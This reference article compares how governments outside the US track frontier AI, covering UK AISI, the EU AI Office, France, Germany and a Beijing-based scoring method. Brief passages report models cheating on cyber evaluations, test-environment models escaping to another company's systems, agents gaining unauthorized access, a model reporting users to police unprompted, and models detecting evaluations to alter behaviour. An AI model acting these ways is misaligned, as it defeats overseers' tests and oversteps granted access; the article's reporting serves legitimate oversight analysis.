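# How well governments outside the United States understand frontier AI, and how this is judged

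## What it means for a government to understand frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. These models write software, answer expert questions and, as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model at the frontier one year is often ordinary the next. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples, all from American companies. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

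A dependent state still has to plan early for what the models can do. Many useful responses to AI risk lie outside AI, such as hardening power grids and hospitals against cheaper cyberattacks or expanding biodefence. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, points out that such measures take time to scale up. A government that first hears of a capability when criminals use it has lost time it needed to put them in place.

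To understand frontier AI, a government needs situational awareness, which is an accurate, current grasp of what the technology can do, where it is heading and what it means for the country. (Researchers also use the phrase for an AI model's knowledge of its own situation.) *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, instead uses "strategic awareness", meaning that public institutions are equipped to "accurately perceive, interpret and communicate" what is happening at the frontier and what it implies. In practice, this means tracking capabilities, studying their effects on society, assessing threats to national security, and gathering intelligence on how the country compares with its rivals.

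Egan and her co-authors use nearly the same verbs (detect, analyse, communicate), but they also require that information flow from developers to the state and that the state have analysts who can put it in context. Both accounts treat awareness as a capacity of the state that depends on staff and communication channels. Knowledge in a government is spread across many people, so one well-informed minister does not make the government aware, and neither does an excellent laboratory if officials don't read its memos.

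Put together, the two accounts give four parts:

1. knowing what current models can do;
2. judging the direction and speed of change;
3. working out the consequences for the country;
4. getting all of this to the people who decide.

Knowing what current models can do is harder than reading a scoreboard. Negele and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier": in 2025 a model could sometimes do hours of a junior programmer's work and still fail to run a small vending machine business reliably. Test scores can mislead as well. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold.)

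A single model release is a poor guide to the direction and speed of AI progress. Negele and colleagues note that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored on trend on several widely used benchmarks. Many commentators were nonetheless underwhelmed, and some declared that AI had hit a wall. An official who followed the headlines at the time would have drawn the wrong conclusion, but plotting two years of results would probably have prevented the mistake.

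To understand the consequences of frontier AI, governments need labour economists, grid engineers and military planners as well as people who test models. They also need somewhere to record the findings. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the state's main risk ranking, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). So British testers could correctly identify a danger three years away and the assessment would still leave it out.

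Mengesha and colleagues doubt that prediction deserves so much weight. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not account for the symptomless spread of COVID-19. They propose that governments ask what they must be able to do across many possible futures, without first ranking those futures by likelihood. This is a fair objection to relying entirely on forecasts, but a weaker one to awareness as a whole, because their method still needs someone to watch for agreed signposts and revise the plan when one appears.

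The last part, reaching decision makers, is easy to neglect because it looks like routine office work. UK AISI assigned this to a dedicated "strategic awareness team", which tracks warning signs and writes briefs for senior decision makers.

### Building, owning, using and regulating

Countries often advertise strengths in AI other than awareness. Negele and colleagues assess awareness separately from a country's position in the industry and the quality of its plans, because a country can fall short on any one of these alone. For example, it can understand AI well but lack the means to act, or have ample means but spend them on the wrong thing.

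Take building models. American companies make most of the strongest ones, yet Egan and colleagues write that the American government has no automatic view of the frontier and is "playing catch-up" with a few companies' expertise. Britain is closer to the reverse case. Google DeepMind works in London but belongs to an American company, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) rests Britain's standing on the "world-leading credibility" of its testing institute. (Chatham House is itself a London institution, so a small discount may be in order.)

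A government can also own computing power without understanding the models that run on it. The United Arab Emirates' state-backed investment vehicle, MGX, is one of the main funders of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres. Paying for a data centre brings returns and perhaps a claim on capacity, but it doesn't teach the investor what OpenAI's models can do. Several Emirati leaders are reportedly "true believers" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They may turn out to be right, but that belief doesn't give them the knowledge they would gain from testing models.

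Governments can use and regulate AI without understanding it well. They already use it in foreign policy, but *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) finds that they have limited ability to scrutinise the systems they deploy. The European Union has the broadest legal powers over frontier developers of any jurisdiction outside the producer states, but Negele and colleagues judged in late 2025 that the office holding those powers was too small to keep the EU's institutions informed about AI.

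### The testing institutes

Much of the public evidence comes from AI safety institutes, state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models and advise government. Their staff measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, try to break its safeguards, publish some of the results and brief officials on others. Their work can lead developers to change their products. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said the British and American institutes had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

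Three bodies matter most here. The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is part of the UK's science and technology ministry. Its American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and most of the literature still calls it CAISI. It is now listed on NIST's website under the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a name that reflects a September 2026 executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and it has no mandate for defence or national security.

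### Five routes to knowledge

A government outside the United States can learn about frontier models in five ways. These differ in what the government learns, how late it learns it, and who can cut off its access.

Governments get their earliest look at a frontier model through pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Developers can switch off safeguards for official testers, who then see the most the model can do, including tasks it would refuse to do for ordinary customers. Egan and colleagues observe that once a frontier model shows a capability, cheaper, foreign or openly available models reliably show it a short time later, so early testing also gives a government a rough idea of what its adversaries will soon be able to download.

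All of this depends on goodwill, which is a weakness. In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave AISI and CAISI early access, but the documentation for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with government. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that CAISI has since signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which help the US government first. The US government can also block foreign access. In June 2026 it required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner, and the company disabled them for everyone because it could not sort its users quickly. Even early access can start too late, because incidents can happen while a company is still testing its models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models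 in its own test environment had escaped and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, and foreign governments depended on OpenAI to tell them about it.

The EU AI Office has what Negele and colleagues call a "globally unique legal mandate" to gather information from frontier companies, even those unwilling to share it. The office mostly receives documentation and answers to questions. When it receives them depends on legal deadlines and on whether officials know what to ask, so the mandate is most useful if the office already understands a good deal about frontier AI. Companies may also volunteer less information to a body that can punish them than to one that cannot. Egan and colleagues relay a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer against helping government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of possible liability and regulation,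 though a single second-hand anecdote is weak evidence.

Officials in a country with its own AI developers can learn what training costs, which methods failed and what engineers expect next, sometimes before training ends. Testing a finished model can't provide this information. But a domestic company can inform officials about the frontier only to the extent that its own work has reached it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places both France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the frontier on estimated computing power, and Negele and colleagues put Mistral's best model six to twelve months behind the leaders in late 2025. Outside the United States, only China has domestic developers close to the frontier.

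Public sources such as company reports and benchmark scores are free and usually appear on or near release day, but the companies choose what goes into them. Anthropic once disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to show initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to police or journalists. The disclosure drew criticism, and later tests found similar behaviour in several rivals' models. Anyone ranking models by their published faults would have marked down the most candid company. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect there is also a bias in the other direction, since alarming announcements about a model's powers can help a company attract investors.

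Open-weight models are the part of the public record that a government can check for itself. Anyone can download their parameters, so a ministry can test them without permission for as long as it likes, and no foreign directive can take its copy away. Most states can obtain the hardware to run them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more specialised chips can run on a single cluster of a few chips.

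A country that relies only on open-weight models to study frontier AI sees new capabilities months after they appear in closed models. UK AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and has consistently found the leading open-weight models behind the closed ones. It estimated the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

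Finally, governments can read each other's work. One week after the Chinese model Kimi K3 was released, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of it in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The national testing bodies also meet as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI records a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Readers of a shared report get the conclusions and some of the method, but they have to trust the tester's set-up, and they get the report only when the tester chooses to share it. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August. NIST still lists draft guidance from the centre, open for comment until February 2027, but guidance on how to test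 is a poor substitute for test results.

### Proxies and secrets

No one can directly observe how well a government understands AI, so every comparison between countries relies on measurable proxies, such as budgets or published tests. A budget shows effort, but a government can spend it on the wrong people. Access to frontier AI gives a government only the opportunity to understand it. A strategy document may reflect only the skill of the person who drafted it. Policy is also an unreliable guide, because a government can understand a danger well and still decide not to act on it for financial reasons or to protect an alliance.

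Composite scores have the same problems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' readiness in six dimensions and finds the most progress in "institutions and organization". That is a finding about governance, and it would also be expected if new offices are the easiest thing for outsiders to see. The OECD, which publishes its own AI index, warns that comparable data are scarce. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) sensibly concludes that such indicators should not be treated as a complete picture of how well a country governs.

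The core review behind Negele and colleagues' assessment covers only publications in English, which favours governments that write in English. They also suggest that awareness helped Britain gain access to American models for testing. It may have, but access also produces awareness, and Britain might have been given access anyway as a close ally of the United States.

Secret work is the largest gap in the public evidence of what governments understand. NIST assigns CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations", which leaves open the possibility of classified ones. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a testing group that includes the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service. Egan and colleagues argue that thoroughly assessing whether a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons requires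 both government expertise and classified data. Other countries' intelligence services have the same reasons to examine models and to keep their findings secret.

The amount of knowledge kept secret probably varies between governments. France's national security secretariat jointly supervises the country's testing institute, so some French knowledge may never be published, whereas the EU AI Office has no security mandate and presumably less to hide. A public comparison is therefore likely to understate how much countries with strong intelligence services know, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate. Secrecy also limits how useful the knowledge is. An assessment that only a few cleared officials may read can guide a defence minister, but it does little to help the labour ministry or hospitals, which also have to prepare.

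## Staff, budgets and legal powers in Europe

Negele and colleagues spend only a few pages on how well European governments follow frontier AI, but those pages are probably the most direct comparison published. Between July and November 2025 the team reviewed about 300 academic papers, official reports and industry analyses, stopping when further searches added little. Their study is a narrative review without scores, so the comparison rests on their judgement of what they read. They called Britain's institute "a particularly advanced example" of state capacity and described the continent as improving but behind.

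The table sets out what they reported in late 2025.

| Government | Main body | Money | Staff | Security mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI | £100m at the start, £240m more pledged in 2025 | At least 300 across AISI and its ministry (estimate) | Yes |
| European Union | EU AI Office | €46m at the start | Six units and two advisers; no headcount | No |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | No figure | No figure | Yes |
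| Germany | None | No figure | Scattered AI units; no headcount | No central body |

A year later the German row is out of date, and the British and EU rows are incomplete.

### Britain's institute

Much of AISI's lead comes from how it hires. A British ministry normally fills posts through a formal competition and pays within fixed grades, so it struggles to compete with AI companies for staff. When the government set up AISI as a "start-up in government", it gave it wide exemptions from the hiring rules and the pay structure. The government says AISI had a team of leading researchers within three months.

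Even with the exemptions, AISI cannot match private pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with drawing top technical people into government at salaries below those in industry. AISI's website offers recruits computing resources and "priority access to top models", which may make up some of the difference. Access to models therefore helps AISI recruit, and skilled staff give developers a reason to keep granting access. If access stopped for long, AISI could struggle to recruit skilled staff, and developers could then have less reason to restore it.

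According to the website, the technical staff number over 100 and include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These former employees know some things about how those companies train models that testing can't reveal, but that knowledge becomes outdated within a year or two of their leaving.

AISI's funding has grown again since the study. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120m in October. Added to the earlier £100m and £240m, this brings announcements since 2023 to £460m, a total over several years rather than an annual budget. The official figures are hard to reconcile. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office counted £200m from the last spending review, apparently for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services combined, but Negele and colleagues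 report £240m from the 2025 review for AISI alone. The two counts may cover different years, but rankings of countries by spending are likely to contain errors of this size.

The October package also funded work on the consequences of AI, which model testers are not especially well placed to do. It set aside £10m a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, and £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200m in credits for their models, twice the public funding. Its scientists may learn a lot about those models, but it would be awkward for them to report that one was dangerous.

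AISI's strategic awareness team is responsible for getting findings to decision-makers. Its staff are supposed to watch for warning signs, write briefs and carry out "deep dives on critical uncertainties" about where AI is heading and what effects it will have. Negele and colleagues take this description from a 2024 job advertisement, which is good evidence of what managers wanted from a new recruit but does little to show that ministers read the team's work.

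Better evidence came in November 2026, when AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. On 30 November, the day after AISI wrote the letter, Burnham read two passages of it aloud to a committee of senior MPs. The transcript is in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) by Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the questions and who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair. Two months earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the government had given Leung a second post as security adviser to its AI Taskforce.

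That is a short route from testers to ministers. But one dramatic letter doesn't show how often less dramatic findings reach ministers this way, and a warning gets a prime minister's attention more easily than news that little has changed.

### Asking for access and demanding it

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this, and that developers' goodwill is no longer certain. In autumn 2026 AISI lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked companies to hold models back. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British law and policy. Several others also concern information, including gaps in incident reporting, safety evidence before release, independent checks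 on companies' claims and protection for whistleblowers.

The government has not committed to filling these gaps. In a letter to the committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government did promise to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers would learn more from these reports about the victims of AI-assisted attacks than about the models used in them.

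In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act has since August 2025 obliged developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

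The Commission's new powers go up in steps:

1. It can demand documents and answers from a developer, under Article 91 of the Act.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, under Article 92.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk.
4. It can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m. Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That would give the Commission a legal right to the access AISI gets by invitation, but officials would first have to know that an unreleased model existed and was worth inspecting.

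The Commission has used its power to request information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, so some accounts give that date. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

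TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two lines of questioning from the Commission. One concerned the risks of the most advanced models, after a summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained unauthorized access to systems. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and was aimed particularly at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published their training summaries. Only the first has much to do with understanding frontier AI, so the figure of "more than 30 companies" overstates how many the Commission has asked about dangerous capabilities.

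On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time Brussels had raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Coverage up to early December describes requests, questions and warnings, but no compulsory evaluation, withdrawal or fine.

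It is hard to say whether a government learns more under the British or the EU arrangement. AISI's staff test models directly, often before release, and can change a test when the first result looks odd. The Commission relies mostly on documents, but it can question unwilling developers, and Britain has no comparable power. The EU's right to incident reports may prove its most useful advantage, because outside testers cannot observe an accident inside a company's own systems.

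To learn from the answers, the AI Office needs people who can tell a thorough safety report from an evasive one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, or about one for each company that received a request. AISI reports having over 100 technical staff, but that figure is self-reported and covers research as well as testing, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the AI Office appears to have far fewer specialists than AISI, despite its stronger legal powers. Negele and colleagues blame slow recruitment and rigid pay scales, which the AI Office, unlike AISI, cannot avoid.

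Regulators also have a technical reason to doubt written evidence. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works for simple systems kept secret by their owners, but becomes less effective with frontier models, because recent ones can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A company could then report its results honestly and still mislead the regulator. AISI's testers face the same problem, but they can at least look for signs of it themselves.

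Legal powers over a product depend on the product being sold. A developer can keep a model out of the EU or offer it only to chosen partners elsewhere. The EU's right to documents was little help when it was excluded from Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

The AI Office has begun to provide some of the information that Negele and colleagues thought it was too small to provide. On 16 November it presented a review of recent developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. Uuk reports that the review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which are sensible subjects for judging where AI is heading as well as how it performs now. The chair of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the heads of the independent scientific panel also took part. The briefing was for advisers and officials rather than heads of government.

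### France, Germany and the smaller countries

In late 2025 France was the only EU member state with an AI safety institute. The government had grouped existing evaluation and security institutes into a consortium called INESIA. Unlike the AI Office, INESIA has an explicit national security mandate. Critics cited by Negele and colleagues say that it lacks AISI's stable budget and flexibility, and that its member institutes may compete with each other or keep their findings to themselves.

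The criticism is plausible, but a consortium has advantages. France could start with existing staff, and its security specialists could stay in the agencies that hold the classified data. Negele and colleagues offer no evidence on whether a minister who asks INESIA about a new model gets one answer or several, which would be the real test.

Germany has changed most since the study, which reported AI units in the chancellery, five ministries and agencies such as the federal cybersecurity office, but nobody responsible for combining their knowledge. Germany did not take part in the International Network, and its government had made no concerted effort to recruit leading AI scientists. Many of the best-qualified Germans worked in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes.

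On 8 June 2026 the German government decided to found an AI safety and security institute. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), its tasks are to assess the risks of AI and to review laws for use in a crisis, and the government also hopes to encourage exchange with other states. The institute began work in Berlin at the end of August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

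In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe the institute's scope as still unsettled that month and its beginnings as "virtual". They argue for making it a GmbH, a limited company, on grounds of pay and flexibility. Ordinary public pay scales do not attract people who can test frontier models, a problem that Britain solved with exemptions. If the German institute opens with posts on ordinary pay and a broad list of duties, it could spend its first years writing guidance. Its task of reviewing crisis laws is a little worrying, because lawyers can do it without testing a model.

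The new institute can at least use tools built elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running model tests. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Both make it cheaper for a latecomer to start testing, but a government that relies on British tools will tend to miss whatever British testers miss.

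The study's comparison leaves out the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. According to the study, only France had an institute in late 2025, so the Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Finnish governments had none. This is weak evidence that they understood little about frontier AI. Germany had no institute before June 2026 either, but German officials who understood frontier AI were working in half a dozen places.

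The Dutch government may also learn from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML's orders give an early hint of how much computing power the world will have. The company is a source of bargaining power, as Negele and colleagues say, but a government that talks to it regularly could also learn about the supply of chips. It would learn very little this way about what the models running on those chips can do.

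### How much the comparison can prove

Negele and colleagues define awareness by the work a government must do, but they compare governments mostly by their budgets, staff, mandates and hiring rules. They do not grade how well any government does that work, or check whether officials in London understood AI more accurately in 2025 than officials in Paris or Berlin.

Rost's paper shows what a stricter procedure would look like. Rost asks the same six questions about each of six governance arrangements, including AISI and the AI Act, rates the answers on a four-point scale, and gives the evidence for each rating so that other analysts can dispute it. The ratings cover qualities such as legitimacy and accountability, so they are little help in judging knowledge, and one person made them all. Still, nobody seems to have assessed awareness with even this much structure.

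The estimate of 300 British staff is the weakest number in the study. Its footnote cites only a "UK government source", with no name, date or breakdown. The figure covers people who work on "various aspects of strategic awareness and AI policy" across AISI and its ministry, so it mixes testers with officials who draft regulation or promote British AI companies. It leaves out the AI units in the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office. The study also has no matching figure for any other country. A similarly broad count of AI officials across all the German ministries might make Germany look better staffed.

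The figure may also describe a ministry that no longer exists in that form. By November 2026 the Commons committee was overseeing a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the AI minister was writing from the Cabinet Office, but AISI's website still listed the institute under the old science department. Anyone updating the figure would first have to work out which officials to count.

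Budgets are hard to compare because the bodies do different work. The AI Office had less than half of AISI's initial funding, and only one of its six units had AI safety in its name. Others dealt with robotics, innovation and health. The gap in funding for studying frontier models was therefore probably wider than the gap in total funding. However, AISI's money also pays for research into making models safer, which adds less to ministers' knowledge of what those models can do.

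Britain's first place is still fairly secure despite these objections, because it does not depend on the figure of 300 or on any one budget. AISI's staff test models before release, publish results and have a visible channel to the prime minister, and no other body in the comparison had all of these in late 2025. The size of Britain's lead is much less certain. The order of the others is also much less certain, because the evidence on France is thin and the German institute has barely started.

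The study's independence also deserves some scepticism. RAND Europe lists AI safety and security institutes and the European Commission among its clients, and the people who write such studies belong to the same small community that staffs these bodies and argues for more of them. The study ends by recommending a large preparedness report with a "world-class team", and it describes expanding state capacity as mainly a matter of political will. These conclusions are what one would expect from such a group. However, philanthropic donors paid for the work, no client commissioned it, and the institutional facts are mostly easy to check.

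Germany's decision in June 2026 to set up an institute fits either reading. The government may have looked at its scattered units and seen the same gap that Negele and colleagues had described six months earlier, or it may have heard this community argue for an institute so often that setting one up became the easiest response.

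## Scoring countries from public documents

Negele and colleagues compared European governments by reading widely and then using their judgement, which makes the comparison hard for others to check. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is more mechanical. Its assessors used public documents to answer the same 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, then converted the answers into ratings using rules printed in an appendix.

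The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, best known for its yearly summit in Wuzhen, China. It released the assessment at the 2026 summit, which closed on 5 November, according to 夏 (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕*. In March it had announced plans for an annual series (World Internet Conference, 2026). Later editions would be useful because a single round of ratings can't show whether a country is keeping up.

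Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The sample includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, China, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Israel, but not the Netherlands, Spain or the Nordic countries. The assessors chose countries partly by how much they publish, so secretive governments were less likely to be included.

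### From answers to tiers

The 130 questions sit under 22 indicators, which the assessors group into six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation;
- technical safety and evaluation;
- verification and compliance;
- risk monitoring, early warning and response;
- accountability, including for AI agents and open-weight models;
- international cooperation and capacity building.

The assessors noted the publishing body, document, date and web address for every answer. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026. Actions, such as an investigation or an emergency exercise, count only if they happened between January 2024 and that date. A general cybersecurity law does not count unless it mentions AI. Passing a rule is not proof that a government applies it. An answer of "no" means only that the assessors found nothing in the places they looked.

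Each indicator then gets one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The assessors don't add up points, but start with the conditions for S and work down, assigning the first tier whose conditions the country meets.

Scoring by tiers instead of points can change a country's result considerably. Indicator 4.1, on monitoring risks, is the closest of the 22 to situational awareness. Its tier S requires five things: an official body responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report, regular publication, warnings issued since 2024, and updates to the list of risks or the monitoring rules. A country with everything except the responsible body would score 80% under a points system, but here it gets a C because tiers S, A and B all require that body.

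The method usefully prevents a government from making up for a missing essential with many easy extras. But the scores then depend heavily on which items the assessors treated as essential and how they read a few words.

### A worked example: red teaming in Britain and Germany

Indicator 2.3 shows how much interpretation matters. It covers red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and tests of whole AI systems. The tiers below are this reference's own illustration, not results from the World Internet Conference.

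The indicator has four questions:

- **Red-team results:** have domestic institutions published any for specific models or systems?
- **Pre-release checks:** do arrangements exist for assessing safety before deployment?
- **System tests:** have domestic institutions published evaluations of whole systems or agents?
- **Guidance:** is there official guidance on red teaming or evaluation methods?

| Tier | What a country needs |
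|---|---|
| S | Red-team results, pre-release checks and system tests |
| A | Red-team results and system tests; or pre-release checks, system tests and guidance |
| B | Red-team results; or pre-release checks plus either system tests or guidance |
| C | Any one of pre-release checks, system tests or guidance |
| D | None of the four |

Britain passes easily on system tests. AISI published the results of an international agent-testing exercise in July 2025, and in December it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. Britain also passes on red-team results, because AISI has attacked the safeguards of named products from OpenAI and Anthropic, though a strict assessor might quibble that the companies themselves published some of the findings.

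The question about pre-release checks is hard to score for Britain. AISI tests models before release, but only by invitation. The appendix's question is only whether "arrangements exist", which a standing voluntary practice would satisfy. But the sources it lists for this question are national legal databases and EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, and someone who looked only there would find no British arrangement. So Britain gets S if voluntary testing counts and A if it doesn't. Guidance doesn't change its tier in either case.

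Germany meets the standard for pre-release checks because of EU law, although it has done nothing itself. The assessors credit EU regulations to France, Germany and Italy, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them. Germany's own AI safety institute had only just opened at the evidence cutoff, so it had no test results. If only state bodies counted, Germany would get a C, or a B with some official guidance on testing.

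But the questions are about "domestic institutions", which covers universities and companies, and the listed sources for system tests include a public archive of research papers. One German university paper on attacking a named model and another on evaluating an agent would raise Germany to S. German computer scientists publish a lot on AI security, so a thorough search would very probably find both.

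| Reading of the rules | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing and university papers both count | S | S |
| University papers count, voluntary testing doesn't | A | S |
| Voluntary testing counts, university papers don't | S | C, or B with official guidance |

Germany scores higher than Britain in the middle row. That is defensible as a measure of how well each country is equipped for governance, since Germany has a binding law and Britain relies on goodwill. But Britain's government knew more than Germany's in August 2026 about what frontier models can do, given AISI's long head start.

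Under indicator 2.1, on safety research, university papers alone earn a country a C, and an A requires both a national research body or programme and an official report. This makes 2.1 more reliable than 2.3 for judging governments.

### What the assessors found

The World Internet Conference describes a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of the 24 countries that reached this level on the indicators most relevant to understanding frontier AI.

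| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of risk signals | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Response to incidents and review afterwards | Around 40% |
| Red teaming and system-level evaluation | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Around a quarter |

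Governments in 16 countries (two-thirds of the sample) have a settled system for monitoring AI risks, but at most nine countries (fewer than 40%) have a settled practice of testing AI models. So at least half a dozen governments monitor AI risks in a country with no settled testing practice. They presumably depend on what developers and foreign institutes choose to publish.

Even the two-thirds figure probably overstates attention to the frontier. An official body can meet the conditions with regular bulletins on deepfakes and fraud, which are serious problems but can be caused by models well behind the best. The question about updates is similarly loose. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Stanford researcher as saying that China's national cybersecurity standards committee has updated its AI safety framework three times. Those updates are a good sign and would help China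 towards tier S on monitoring, but an assessor could give credit for them without asking whether they had caught up with the latest models.

Only about six of the 24 countries have a stable way of receiving and handling reports of AI incidents. This is the most worrying of the low figures, because outside testing cannot reveal accidents inside a company.

Richer countries do better overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones do about equally well, and much worse than the rich group. The assessors give each country a letter rating on each indicator but publish no totals, dimension scores or ranking, and they warn against reading the ratings as a ranking. Adding up the letters to rank countries would also be misleading, because it would give rules on certificates and complaints as much weight as the ability to test a model.

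### Limits of the assessment

The study assesses governance readiness, and perhaps six of its 22 indicators bear directly on what a government knows. No indicator covers whether findings reach decision-makers. The closest ones cover whether a coordinating body has held meetings or produced documents. The indicators also don't measure accuracy, so a national risk report that said AI progress had ended would earn the same "yes" as one that got the trend right.

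The assessors counted only public information and excluded military uses. Both choices are reasonable in a study that outsiders should be able to check, but they leave out secret work.

The results also went out of date quickly because of the August cut-off. AISI's temporary loss of early access to American models, Burnham's new Cabinet committee and nearly all of the German institute's work came too late to be counted.

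The group that rated the countries works at Beijing institutions and at the conference itself. World Internet Conference (2025) names Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as leaders of the programme behind the work. A third co-lead, from Renmin University in Beijing, joined them for the 2026 edition. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, but also of the British Standards Institution and the French organisation SaferAI.

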